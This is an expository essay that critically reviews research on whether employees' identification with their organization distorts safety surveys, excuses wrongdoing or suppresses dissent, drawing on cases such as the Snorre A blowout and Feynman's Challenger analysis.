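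In *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, Hjellvik and Sætrevik (2020) found that chemical tanker crews' answers about attitudes, awareness and behavior did not predict the company's incident records over the following year in the way they had expected. They had published their predictions in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the best-looking result afterwards. An exploratory analysis did find a link between self-reported safe behavior and the records, but it deserves less weight because they looked for it after the planned test had failed.

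### The Snorre A blowout

On 28 November 2004, the crew of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, lost control of a damaged well, and gas escaped through the seabed. According to World Oil (2008), most of the crew left by helicopter while about 35 people stayed. They broke several safety rules to restore the main power, and eventually stopped the flow by pumping drilling mud into the well. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reports that the operator, Statoil, held an inquiry and blamed inadequate planning, poor understanding of the risk and a failure to follow the company's governing documents. A longer analysis, summarized in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), found weaknesses in organization, management, systems and work processes.

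The platform's employees had answered a safety culture survey the year before the blowout. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared its results with two investigations of the blowout. According to the account of this comparison in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), the survey gave no warning, and its results were nearly the opposite of what the investigators found.

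Loyalty to Statoil is not an obvious explanation, because the company had only just become the operator when the employees answered the survey. The field passed from Saga Petroleum to Norsk Hydro in 2000 and to Statoil in 2003, according to Equinor Industriminne, a website on the company's industrial history. The employees may have identified with the platform or with each other instead. Or they may have answered accurately about the work they could see, while a few people planned the well operation badly out of their sight. The latter is consistent with the fact that the crew members who stayed behind brought the well under control.

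Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report a similar case from the Dutch air force. In September 2013, 31 of the 76 members of a helicopter squadron completed a safety survey. For each question, they chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron. The descriptions ranged from a very poor safety culture to an excellent one, but were unlabeled and in random order. In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The crews had described themselves as more open, and better at learning from earlier incidents, than the accident investigators found. The copilot had noticed the post but said nothing because it seemed far enough away. A similar accident had happened three years earlier.

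Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that if such surveys predict anything, they predict the opposite of what they appear to show. A few dozen questionnaires and one accident are far too little evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also used their own judgment to match the investigators' findings to the survey questions. Accident investigators start from a failure and look for its causes, so they would probably describe almost any workplace less favorably than its employees do. A fair test would have the same investigators examine a squadron that hadn't had an accident. The Snorre A comparison also relies on investigators who started from a failure.

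Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, examined survey data from before three major close calls on Norwegian offshore installations. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier. If scores were unrelated to the risk of a major close call, one or two below-average scores out of three would be the most likely result.

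A survey can help rank many plants yet fail to identify the one that is about to have a blowout. If shutdowns at nuclear plants followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that about 38 in 100 plants with above-average survey scores had more shutdowns than the typical plant. Steijn (2024) writes that research has not yet established whether safety culture and safety performance are related at all. The findings on nuclear plants and offshore leaks make it likely that they are, but a regulator who skipped an inspection because of a good survey score would be taking a serious risk.

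No one yet knows how much identification adds to these scores. The nuclear industry could find out fairly cheaply by including Mael and Ashforth's six statements in its next survey. If identification inflates the ratings, plants whose staff identify more strongly should score higher than other plants with the same record of shutdowns and inspection findings.

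## Do strongly identified employees excuse wrongdoing or take part in it?

Safety climate surveys usually reach employees when nobody has accused the company of anything. Once somebody does, employees who identify with the company have more to protect. Suppose a newspaper reports that Ruth's managers postponed a storage tank inspection to save money. Ruth might tell her family that the reporter got it wrong, or that every chemical company does the same. A manager might later ask her to backdate the inspection record. Researchers have studied such excuses and dishonesty more directly than they have studied how employees perceive danger, though mostly by asking employees what they would say or do.

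### A cousin asks about the lawsuit

Ploeger and Bisel asked 318 full-time working adults to imagine a family reunion. A cousin has read online that the participant's real employer may face a class action lawsuit for discriminating against women, and wants to know what the participant thinks. Participants typed their replies.

Ploeger and Bisel randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the story. In the ambiguous version, the participant had heard only office gossip, and nobody was sure that discrimination had occurred or that anyone would sue. In the certain version, the participant had read official reports and heard about the discrimination from trusted female colleagues, and the company had just settled the case.

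Two coders then counted the defenses in each reply. A reply that readily admitted the company's guilt scored zero. The coders recognized five kinds of defense:

| Defense | Example |
|---|---|
| Praising the employer | "I am proud to be a member of its team" |
| Closing the subject | "I am not at liberty to comment" |
| Denying the accusation | "No, it is not our organization" |
| Casting doubt on the accusation | "There are two sides to every story" |
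| Playing the matter down | "There is not a company out there that is perfect" |

Participants who identified more strongly with their employer used more defenses, but identification accounted for only about 2 percent of the variance. Each extra point on the five-point identification scale went with about 0.3 more defenses per reply. The version of the story made a bigger difference, with participants using an average of 1.72 defenses in the ambiguous version and 1.04 in the certain one. That gap corresponds to a difference of more than two points in identification.

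Some of those defenses were reasonable, such as saying that there are two sides to the story after hearing only gossip. The coders counted this as a defense whether it came from loyalty or caution. Caution is a weaker explanation in the other version, where participants still used about one defense each even though the wrongdoing was certain. But even there, someone who said they were not at liberty to comment may have been concerned about legal risk to the company.

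Ploeger and Bisel also asked participants how intense, forceful, emotional and passionate they had felt while replying. Identification accounted for 5 percent of the variance in these ratings, which Ploeger and Bisel treat as a second sign of defensiveness. However, the ratings don't show whether a participant was defending the company. An employee who was furious with the company and admitted its guilt would score zero for defenses and high for intensity. The two measures correlated at only 0.15. The result therefore shows that strongly identified employees felt more strongly about the accusation, and some may have felt betrayed.

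The link between identification and defenses may also have other causes. Ploeger and Bisel assigned the stories at random but could not do the same with identification. Longer-serving employees identified more and used more defenses, so something else about long service, such as having friends among the accused or holding a senior post, could explain part of the link. Participants also filled in the identification questionnaire last, and defending the company to a cousin in writing may have made them feel closer to it. The story itself doesn't seem to have changed how they felt about their employer, because identification was about the same after both versions.

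Ploeger and Bisel found that stronger identification went with more defenses of the organization, after adjusting for whether participants had read a version in which its guilt was certain or one in which it was ambiguous. They conclude that strongly identified employees defend their organization even when its guilt is certain. Their analysis doesn't quite show this, because they did not report whether identification went with more defenses among those who read the certain version. If the whole effect came from the ambiguous version, strongly identified employees would only be giving their employer the benefit of a real doubt.

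The replies also show what people would tell a relative, which may differ from what they believe. Ruth, for example, could think her managers behaved badly and still not want to discuss it over dinner. The story reminded every participant that their own reputation might be at risk.

### How an excuse becomes normal

If Ruth comes to believe her own excuse, she will find it easier to go along with the next postponed inspection. This is why researchers interested in misconduct study moral disengagement, the ways of thinking that make a harmful act seem acceptable. According to Dialogue Review's *How unethical practice is normalized*, managers who fix prices may call it "stabilizing markets", point out that competitors do worse, or say that the act serves a higher purpose. An employee who thinks the company does great good in the world already has such a purpose to cite.

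Colleagues can also give one another excuses. Ashforth, who helped write the six-statement identification questionnaire, worked with Anand on a model of how corruption becomes normal in an organization. *Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas article about the model, describes three processes that reinforce one another: institutionalization, rationalization and socialization. In the article, Anand says that most of the people involved don't set out to be corrupt, and that the behavior creeps up on them.

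Managers at Ruth's plant might postpone one inspection because the contractor is ill. Nothing leaks, so they postpone the next one too, and after two years the schedule assumes a delay (institutionalization). The engineers tell each other that the old schedule was too cautious (rationalization). A graduate then joins the team and learns the late schedule and the reason for it together, from colleagues she likes (socialization), so she may never feel that she has decided to break a rule.

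A related paper, *Business as usual*, argues that employees use shared rationalizations to get rid of regret, and that newcomers learn these rationalizations along with the corrupt practices. Identification could make this easier, because newcomers who want to belong have more reason to accept what the group says. But people could also learn corrupt practices from colleagues without caring about the company. The paper's model explains how decent employees can end up taking part in corruption, but it does not measure how often they do or how much identification contributes.

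Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016) tested part of this idea in three studies in China and the United States. Milesi's *Exemplifying Procedural Justice While Strengthening Organizational Identification* (2024) cites their research as evidence for the idea. In the first study, employees who identified more strongly with their organization reported more unethical acts on its behalf, and moral disengagement statistically accounted for the link. The second study found the same pattern, which was stronger among employees who thought their industry was highly competitive. The third repeated the findings in an experiment with fictional situations.

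Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, combined 67 samples totaling 20,957 people and also found that moral disengagement correlated with more unethical acts on the employer's behalf, as did identification. The correlation with disengagement is not very surprising, though, because someone who agrees that a lie can be acceptable if it protects the company will probably also agree that they would tell one.

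The excuse can also come after the act. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a systematic review, concludes that employees use moral disengagement to deal with the conflict they feel after such an act. It also reports that some employees feel proud of having helped the company and identify with it more as a result. If Ruth backdated the record, she might then convince herself that the date didn't matter and feel more loyal than before. A survey a month later would show identification, disengagement and misconduct together, although the misconduct came first.

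### Would you lie for your employer?

These meta-analyses cover research on unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning unethical acts by employees that are meant to benefit the employer. Most researchers measure it with a questionnaire from *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010). Respondents rate how much they agree that they would help their organization by misrepresenting the truth to make it look good, exaggerating the quality of its products to customers or hiding damaging information from the public. Hiding damaging information matters most to outsiders who rely on employees to tell them about a company's dangers.

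Umphress and colleagues expected employees who identified more strongly with their company to be more willing to act unethically for it. According to BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an article from Bingham's university, they were surprised to find that identification alone was not enough. In both of their surveys, stronger identification was associated with unethical behavior among employees who also believed strongly in returning favors. BYU gives the example of a community activist who works for a manufacturer with generous social programs. Believing in the programs would not by itself lead the activist to cut corners for the company, but the activist would be more likely to do so if they also felt well treated and thought good treatment deserved something in return.

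A much larger survey did find that identification on its own was linked to willingness to lie for the employer. Baur, Soucek and colleagues (2019), in *Unable to Resist the Temptation to Tell the Truth or to Lie*, gave German translations of both questionnaires to 1,269 employees in many organizations. The two measures correlated at 0.26, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, working hours, type of employer, cynicism about the job and how much people cared about being moral.

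Most of these employees were unwilling to lie. Their average score was 2.58 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Stronger identification went with weaker objections to lying, but an employee who identified more strongly than about 84 percent of the others would be expected to score about 2.9, which is still on the disagreeing side.

*Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people. The average correlation between identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior was 0.188 (95 percent confidence interval 0.125 to 0.251), so identification accounts for about 3.5 percent of the variance in this behavior.

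The figure of 0.188 includes an upward correction for unreliable questionnaires. With questionnaires as reliable as the ones Baur and colleagues used, the uncorrected correlation would be about 0.16. A survey of 200 people would miss a true correlation of that size about four times in ten. This could be why some studies, including the first two, found no clear effect of identification alone. The importance of returning favors is also less certain than it looks, because chance can easily make a weak link show up in one group of employees and not in another.

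Dadaboyev and colleagues found a stronger link among men, but this result was only just statistically significant and may not hold up. The link did not depend on employees' age or on how long they had worked for the organization. So although Ruth's nineteen years at the company might make her identify with it more, they wouldn't make a given level of identification more dangerous.

Milesi also cites a larger cross-cultural meta-analysis of 54 studies and 14,836 people. In it, the link between identification and unethical behavior varied with features of national culture, including how individualistic people are and how readily they accept unequal power. The countries also differ in their laws, industries and labor markets, any of which could explain the variation instead. Whatever the cause, the average of 0.188 may not hold in a particular country or company.

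These meta-analyses are less independent than they seem, because they cover the same subject over overlapping years. They also share the weakness of relying largely on employees' own answers, which few people can check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, point out that most of the studies in their meta-analysis used the questionnaire by Umphress and colleagues, which asks employees either what they would do or what they have done.

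False answers could bias the correlation in either direction. A tendency to agree with any statement would make the correlation look too strong. But people who want to make a good impression would say that they care about their company and deny that they would ever lie for it, which would make the correlation look too weak. Pooling 31 samples reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct either bias.

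### Loyalty or self-interest?

A salesperson who exaggerates what a product can do helps the company and also earns a commission. On the questionnaire, the salesperson would agree to exaggerate if it would help the organization, but the answers wouldn't show the commission. Early research assumed that employees did such things mainly out of loyalty or gratitude. For example, *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a theoretical paper by Umphress and Bingham, proposes that identification and good treatment lead employees to overlook the ethics of what they do for the company.

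Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, tested this assumption with another meta-analysis. They sorted the characteristics measured in earlier studies into those that reflect a wish to help others or the organization and those that reflect self-interest. They made eight predictions from each motive, and two of those based on helping proved correct, compared with seven of those based on self-interest. Ignoring sign, the average correlation with unethical pro-organizational behavior was 0.09 for the helping characteristics and 0.33 for the self-interested ones.

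A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variance, and one of 0.09 for less than 1 percent. Employers and regulators who worry only about the most devoted employees are therefore likely to overlook many people who would lie. Baur and colleagues' survey supports this, since among equally identified employees, those who were more cynical about their job were more willing to lie for the organization. Some of them may have thought that lying was part of the job and that nothing there mattered much.

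However, the figure of 0.09 is an average over several characteristics, and the figure for identification may be higher. Dadaboyev and colleagues' estimate for identification alone was twice as high. The figure of 0.33 may partly reflect general dishonesty. Somebody who will break rules whenever it benefits them will score high on most measures of self-interest and also agree to mislead customers, even if they don't especially care about the company's success.

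General dishonesty can't explain why identified employees seem to treat their own employer better. *Ambivalent identification as a moderator* reports a survey of 198 employees in which those who identified more strongly engaged less in behavior that harms the organization, such as stealing from it or wasting its supplies, but only if they didn't have mixed feelings about it. An experiment with 228 American employees, using a fictional scenario, gave broadly similar results. The paper also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which organizational commitment correlated at −0.28 with such behavior. People who didn't mind breaking rules would both lie for the company and steal from it. Strongly identified employees are slightly more willing to lie for the company but appear less willing to steal from it, as you would expect if they were acting out of loyalty.

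Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They combined 55 studies with 18,074 people and found that employees who did more unethical things for the company also did more that broke the organization's own norms (a correlation of 0.23). Part of that correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice, because their definition of norm-breaking was broad enough to include deceiving customers, which the questionnaire on unethical pro-organizational behavior also covers. The same employees also did more voluntary work that helped the organization or its customers (again 0.23), so at least some of them don't appear to care only about themselves.

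The two motives are also hard to separate in practice. Umphress and colleagues suggested in their first paper that employees who believe in returning favors may lie for the company because they expect a reward later. The company's success also supports a strongly identified employee's self-esteem, and stock options would let the employee profit from it too. Steele and colleagues propose a new definition of unethical pro-organizational behavior that allows for both motives.

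It matters which motive is stronger because the remedies differ. A company can discourage the salesperson by no longer paying commission on sales that customers later cancel. That would do little to change Ruth's mind if she backdated a record because she believed the plant was safe and the newspaper unfair. She would need to see that a false record could hurt the company more than a late inspection. Strong identification might even help here, because an employee who cares about the company's long-term future has a reason to refuse to lie for a short-term gain. Bingham, speaking to BYU, argues that a company's questionable behavior tends to grow until somebody exposes it, and that the business then suffers.

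### Catching people in a lie

Baur and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which they could count lies rather than ask people to predict or report their own dishonesty. They told students at a private German university that they would represent it in a competition with two other universities. The students then saw 15 grids of numbers for 15 seconds each and had to say whether they had found two numbers that added up to exactly 10, but not which two. Seven of the grids contained no such pair, so any student who reported finding one there was lying or had made a mistake.

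The researchers had measured before the test how strongly the students identified with the university, which avoids one of the problems with the family reunion study. They had also given half of the students, chosen at random, a tiring task that required self-control. These students first got used to crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to follow complicated rules about which ones to leave. Baur and colleagues expected the task to weaken the students' self-control, so that they would follow their first impulse.

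The tiring task increased lying among students who identified strongly with the university and reduced it among those who identified weakly. The employee survey had already shown that employees who felt drained at the time were more willing to lie for the organization if they identified with it strongly, and less willing if they didn't. Baur and colleagues infer that strongly identified people have a first impulse to lie for their group and need self-control to resist it, while others find it easier to tell the truth. If this is correct, a loyal employee could be less reliable when a reporter calls during a crisis than in a calm interview a month later.

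This is weak support for the idea. Only 71 students remained in the analysis. In the survey of 1,269 employees, the interaction between identification and tiredness explained an additional 1 percent of the variance in willingness to lie. Each extra point on the seven-point tiredness scale went with an increase of only 0.09 points in willingness to lie among strongly identified employees and an equal decrease among weakly identified ones. Psychologists also dispute whether self-control runs down with use. Lying in the student study risked harming only two rival universities, and the students may have lied partly out of self-interest, to appear good at math.

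The experiment randomized tiredness rather than identification. Milesi came closer to randomizing identification in an online study of 138 employees. Half of them, chosen at random, described what made their real supervisor a typical member and representative of their workgroup. The other half described what made theirs a detached stranger in the group. Thinking about a supervisor who belonged raised people's identification with the organization, which averaged 5.58 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.64 in the other group. But the two groups did not differ detectably in their willingness to lie for the organization.

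This is only weak evidence that identification doesn't cause unethical behavior, because the exercise also changed how fairly people thought their workgroup treated them (averages of 5.83 and 4.85). Employees who felt fairly treated were less willing to lie for the organization (a correlation of −0.31), so the increase in perceived fairness could have canceled out an effect of stronger identification.

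Milesi also left out 29 people whose descriptions were unclear or contradicted the instructions. Some had been asked to describe a stranger but praised their supervisor instead. Removing them may have left more people with good supervisors in one group and more with bad supervisors in the other, so the two groups were no longer strictly random.

Even without these problems, the study was too small to detect the effect the meta-analysis predicts. If the whole correlation of 0.188 were due to identification, raising identification by 0.94 points should raise willingness to lie by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. With the 109 people who remained, a difference between the groups would have to be nearly 0.6 points to be statistically significant.

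The effect of identification may also depend on what the group is like. Among employees who thought their workgroup treated people very unfairly, about 15 percent of the sample, describing the supervisor as a model member of the group increased willingness to lie. Milesi attributes this to such a supervisor setting the standard for members' behavior. If people adopt the standards of a group they identify with, the same degree of loyalty could reduce wrongdoing in an honest company and increase it in a dishonest one. The average correlation would then understate the harm in some companies and obscure a benefit in others.

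Milesi ran two more studies, with 413 and 139 employees, and concluded that supervisors who represent the group do increase willingness to lie by strengthening identification. But employees in these studies rated their existing supervisors and were not randomly assigned. An effect of identification therefore appeared only in the studies with weaker designs, not in the one with the strongest. To settle the question, researchers would have to raise identification by about as much as Milesi did, without changing how fairly employees feel treated. They would also need more than 1,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

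## Why do senior people see fewer problems than junior staff?

Suppose the chemical company makes Ruth the manager of her plant. She now sets the inspection schedule she used to follow and has fewer reasons to walk past the storage tanks. She also becomes the person regulators and reporters call. Outsiders hear about a company mostly from its senior people, who tend to think better of it than junior staff do.

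### Executives give the best ratings

Treviño, Weaver and Brown (2008), in *It's Lovely at the Top*, surveyed randomly selected senior managers and lower-level employees in three firms about their organization's ethics. The senior managers were significantly more positive. The researchers had predicted this, largely because they thought a managerial role leads people to identify with the organization and protect its image along with their own.

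A survey of more than 40,000 people at businesses in Brazil, China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States produced a similar result. Executives rated their organization's ethical culture highest, employees without managerial duties rated it lowest, and mid-level managers came in between. The differences between levels were statistically significant in every country except India. Age was unrelated to the answers, so executives don't seem to be more positive simply because they are older.

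Longer-serving executives tended to rate the organization's ethics higher, while longer-serving managers and employees tended to rate them lower. This counts against the idea that long service makes everyone more attached to the organization and therefore more generous in rating it, since ratings would then have risen at every level. Perhaps people who have been promoted over the years see the organization as fairer than people who have been passed over. It could also be that an executive who comes to dislike the company finds it easier to leave than a machine operator does, so the unhappy people who stay are mostly junior.

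Researchers have found a similar gap in ratings of safety, especially in hospitals. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* reports a survey of 18,361 staff at 92 hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Frontline workers gave answers that pointed to a safety problem 1.4 times as often as senior managers, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. That implies about 17 percent of answers from frontline workers and 12 percent from senior managers. Supervisors were in between, at about 15 percent. Most answers at every level pointed to no problem.

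Studies of health care have consistently found that managers are more positive about safety than frontline workers, according to Hickner, Smith and Yount's *Differing perceptions of safety culture across job roles in the ambulatory setting* (2016). Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals’ safety culture gap* describes a 2023 survey of more than a million employees at 200 health systems, in which senior leaders and frontline staff still disagreed.

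Some of the gap may come from the survey questions. When nurses answer a question about whether management takes safety seriously, they are rating their bosses, but senior managers are rating their own work. People are generous when they rate themselves, as the nuclear plant employees were about their own responsibility for safety. A manager who felt no attachment to the hospital could still give it a high score because they think well of their own work.

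### What managers can and can't see

Senior managers also have different information from junior staff. McKnight's, a nursing home industry news outlet, quotes a researcher named Quach, who suggests that senior managers may rate safety higher because they know about all of the organization's safety programs, while care staff don't. The problems that care staff notice don't reach the managers, so each group would be answering honestly from incomplete information.

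The hospital survey gives some support to the idea that senior managers report fewer problems because they are no longer present when problems happen. Among nurses, 19.1 percent of answers from the front line pointed to a problem, compared with 11.5 percent from senior managers. Among physicians, the gap almost disappeared, at 17.0 and 16.1 percent. The researchers point out that most physicians who become senior managers keep treating patients, while most other senior managers stop bedside work when they are promoted.

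Identification could produce the same pattern, though. Physicians may think of themselves as physicians first and hospital executives second. If so, promotion would do less to attach them to the hospital, and they would have less reason to defend it.

When workers and managers rate safety differently, injury records can help show which group is wrong. In one study, researchers gave both groups three safety questionnaires and then tracked injuries over the following year. Workers' scores on two of the three were significantly related to later injuries, while managers' scores were not, and adding them to the workers' scores did not significantly improve the prediction. Managers' averages may be less reliable because a workplace has fewer managers to ask. Even so, the result is a reason to listen to the workers when the two groups disagree.

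A wide gap may itself be a warning. *How differences between manager and clinician perceptions of safety culture impact hospital processes of care* found that hospitals gave better care for conditions such as heart attacks when managers and frontline staff agreed more closely about safety. In the survey of 92 hospitals, those with the widest gaps tended to have the worst safety climates. But this last result is partly arithmetic. If senior managers give similar, fairly high ratings everywhere, the gap will be widest where frontline staff give the lowest ratings. A regulator would then learn little from the gap beyond what the frontline ratings already showed.

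### One in 100, or one in 100,000?

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. All seven people on board were killed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates at NASA and its contractors of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high estimates came from working engineers and the low ones from management. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

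In a later account, Feynman (1987) describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, who had trained as an engineer, wrote that the figure could not be quantified and described how NASA checked the engines. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, then very slightly less, and finally put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000.

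NASA's later calculations showed that the engineers had been closer than the managers. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what the agency had learned in 30 years of flights to calculate how dangerous the early ones had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the resulting risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, which ended with the loss of Challenger. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore about eight times too low, and the managers' was more than 8,000 times too low.

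The engineers' underestimate is more excusable than that comparison suggests. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before the Challenger accident, limited to the dangers NASA understood at the time, would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, or roughly 1 in 60. That is not far from the engineers' estimate. The same defense doesn't work for the estimate of 1 in 100,000, because even the most optimistic of the formal analyses they compare gave 1 in 10,000.

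The accident was evidence that the managers had underestimated the risk. NASA had about a 22 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights by the engineers' estimate, but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance by the managers' estimate.

In 1986, Feynman offered two explanations for why the managers' estimate was so far off. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. A year later he suggested something in between, that NASA had promised Congress too much and its leaders preferred not to hear about difficulties so that they could honestly keep making those promises. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. Leaders who avoid bad news can also teach their subordinates to avoid it, but Feynman's theory depends only on the leaders'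 own reluctance.

NASA managers also had few numerical estimates that conflicted with their view of the risk. During the Apollo program, the agency's risk analysts had predicted such a high chance of a fatal accident that management stopped the analysis to avoid alarming the public.

These explanations don't require the managers to have identified with NASA, although identification would have made the reassuring figure easier to believe. Rank alone doesn't explain the estimates either. Feynman found that managers and engineers in the shuttle's flight software group communicated well and kept to strict standards. Some engineers were also very optimistic. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the main engines, put the risk of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. The Rocketdyne engineers knew the engines as well as anyone, but having built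 them may have made them more confident in them.

### Executives and the reporting of wrongdoing

People who see fewer problems should also object less often. Kennedy of Vanderbilt University and Anderson of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in research on principled dissent, which means trying to protest or change a practice in one's own organization because it is morally wrong. In three studies, they found that holding a high rank makes people less likely to dissent in this way, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior declines* (2017). They argue that people with high rank identify more strongly with the organization, so its unethical practices look more ethical to them and they see no reason to object.

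Kennedy and Anderson began with survey answers from 11,162 employees of the US federal government. Executives' odds of having reported wrongdoing were about 64 percent lower than those of lower-ranking employees. If 20 of every 100 lower-ranking employees had reported wrongdoing, about 8 of every 100 executives would have done so. That difference is much larger than one would expect from the modest gap in hospital safety ratings.

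But executives can often deal with wrongdoing without reporting it. Suppose an engineer at Ruth's plant finds a backdated inspection record. The engineer may only be able to report it, while Ruth, as plant manager, can order a new inspection and discipline whoever signed the record. On a survey about reporting, the engineer would count as having spoken up and Ruth would not, although she did more about the problem.

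Executives may also have different information from junior staff. They may never hear about a practice that everyone on the night shift knows about, or hear only a version that several layers of managers have softened. Or they may know more, for instance that the company's lawyers have already looked into a complaint and found it mistaken. Executives usually have more to lose by reporting wrongdoing, because they put a larger salary at risk and may have approved the practice themselves. An executive in this position could know that the practice is wrong and keep quiet anyway, which is the opposite of what Kennedy and Anderson propose.

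Finally, if people who complain are less likely to be promoted, those who reach the top will have complained less, even if promotion doesn't change how anyone sees the organization.

### A lie worth six dollars

To get around these problems, Kennedy and Anderson randomly gave people high or low rank in the laboratory. The participants were in groups playing a deception game, in which only one side knows how much each of two options would pay. That side sends a message saying which option is better for the other side, which then chooses. The informed side can lie, and it earns more if the other side believes the lie. Here the payoffs were $90 and $84, so a group could gain only $6 by lying.

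Participants could go along with their group's decision or dissent from it. High-ranking participants had 75 percent lower odds of dissenting than low-ranking ones. If 40 of every 100 low-ranking participants had dissented, about 14 of every 100 high-ranking ones would have.

The laboratory experiment is much better evidence than the federal survey that rank itself makes a difference. Participants hadn't earned their rank by being agreeable and had no career there to protect. High-ranking participants also couldn't have been punishing the liars privately. Greed doesn't explain much, since only $6 was at stake for a whole group. But lying to strangers over $6 is a mild offense, and people might accept it more easily than a false inspection record. A real promotion also brings years of new colleagues, new information and higher pay, which a rank lasting one session does not.

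### Is identification the reason?

The experiment gives stronger evidence that high rank reduces dissent than that identification is the reason. Kennedy and Anderson estimated how much high rank raised identification and how much identification in turn reduced dissent. The product of the two is the part of the effect that passes through identification. This estimate was clearly different from zero only when they controlled for gender.

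Random assignment should have spread men and women fairly evenly across the ranks, so adjusting for gender should not change a solid result much. An estimate that isn't clearly different from zero means that the experiment supports Kennedy and Anderson's explanation much less firmly than it supports the effect of rank, though identification may still play a part.

The second half of the calculation has another weakness, because Kennedy and Anderson assigned rank at random but not identification. High rank may also have made participants feel responsible for the group's decision, or obliged to support it in front of the others. People who felt this way would probably also have said they identified with the group, and the calculation would then attribute to identification an effect it didn't cause.

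The effect of rank also looks too large for identification to explain most of it. In the surveys that Dadaboyev and colleagues pooled, identification correlated at 0.188 with unethical behavior on the employer's behalf. It would be a very large change for a laboratory exercise if high rank raised a typical participant's identification above that of about 84 percent of the low-ranking participants. Even then, if identification reduced dissent about as strongly as it is linked to that unethical behavior, the odds of dissent would fall by roughly 30 percent, compared with 75 percent in the game. The comparison is rough because refusing to go along with a group is different from agreeing on a questionnaire that one would lie for an employer. To explain the whole effect, identification would have to matter considerably more in the game than it does in the surveys.

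High rank also reduced dissent from honest decisions. Objecting to a group's decision to tell the truth means arguing for a lie, so a failure to notice wrongdoing can't explain why high-ranking participants objected less. Identification still might, if people who feel at one with a group support whatever it decides, but so might a belief that leaders should back their group. Either way, the effect of rank would depend on what the group had decided. Promotion would make Ruth less likely to stop her engineers if they wanted to skip an inspection, but also less likely to argue for a delay if they insisted on doing it on time.

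## When does identification lead employees to object?

Ruth has worked for her company for nineteen years, and a major leak at her plant would shame her as well as the managers. If she thinks late tank inspections could ruin the company, her loyalty gives her a reason to complain about them. A contractor whose work at the plant ends next month has little reason to object. Albert Hirschman made a similar argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), that loyal members of a declining organization tend to stay and complain when others would leave.

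### The normative conflict model

In 2008, the psychologist Dominic Packer developed this idea into a theory, the normative conflict model. It starts from the finding that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than other members do, which seems to contradict the idea. A norm here is whatever most members do, written down or not.

Members experience normative conflict when they compare what the group does with a standard they think is better. That standard may come from their own morals, a competitor or their profession's code. If Ruth's team routinely inspects tanks late and she never compares this with anything else, she will go along with it, and more willingly than a detached colleague would.

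Once members see a conflict, their reaction depends on how much the group matters to them. Those who identify strongly and think the norm is harming the group will dissent, meaning that they object in order to change the norm. An engineer might, for example, argue that inspections should be done on time. Those who identify weakly have less to gain from improving the group, so they keep quiet or withdraw, as an engineer might by no longer coming to meetings.

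### Students and plagiarism

In *Loyal Deviance*, Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the model in four studies. When asked to recall disagreements within their groups, strong identifiers said they had spoken up for the group's sake. Two experiments then tested whether strong identifiers object to a norm only when they think about how it harms the group.

Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, combined part of these data with a similar unpublished experiment, for a total of 145 University of Toronto students. He told them either that 84 percent of students there had fairly positive attitudes toward plagiarism or that 84 percent favored limits on free speech on campus. He then randomly assigned them to think of ways this opinion could harm either the university community as a whole or individual students. Everyone rated from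 1 to 6 how willing they would be to dissent publicly, for example by giving a speech or writing to the student newspaper.

Among students who had thought about harm to the group, willingness to dissent was 0.31 points higher for each additional point on the six-point identification scale (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.15 to 0.47). It was 0.15 points lower per point of identification among those who had thought about harm to individuals, but that slope is not clearly different from zero.

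Packer randomly assigned which kind of harm the students thought about, so the difference between these two figures is good evidence that thinking about harm to the group changes how strong identifiers react. But the researcher told the students to look for the harm, so they didn't have to notice it on their own. Ruth would have to, because nobody at her plant asks her to spend ten minutes listing the ways late inspections could hurt the company.

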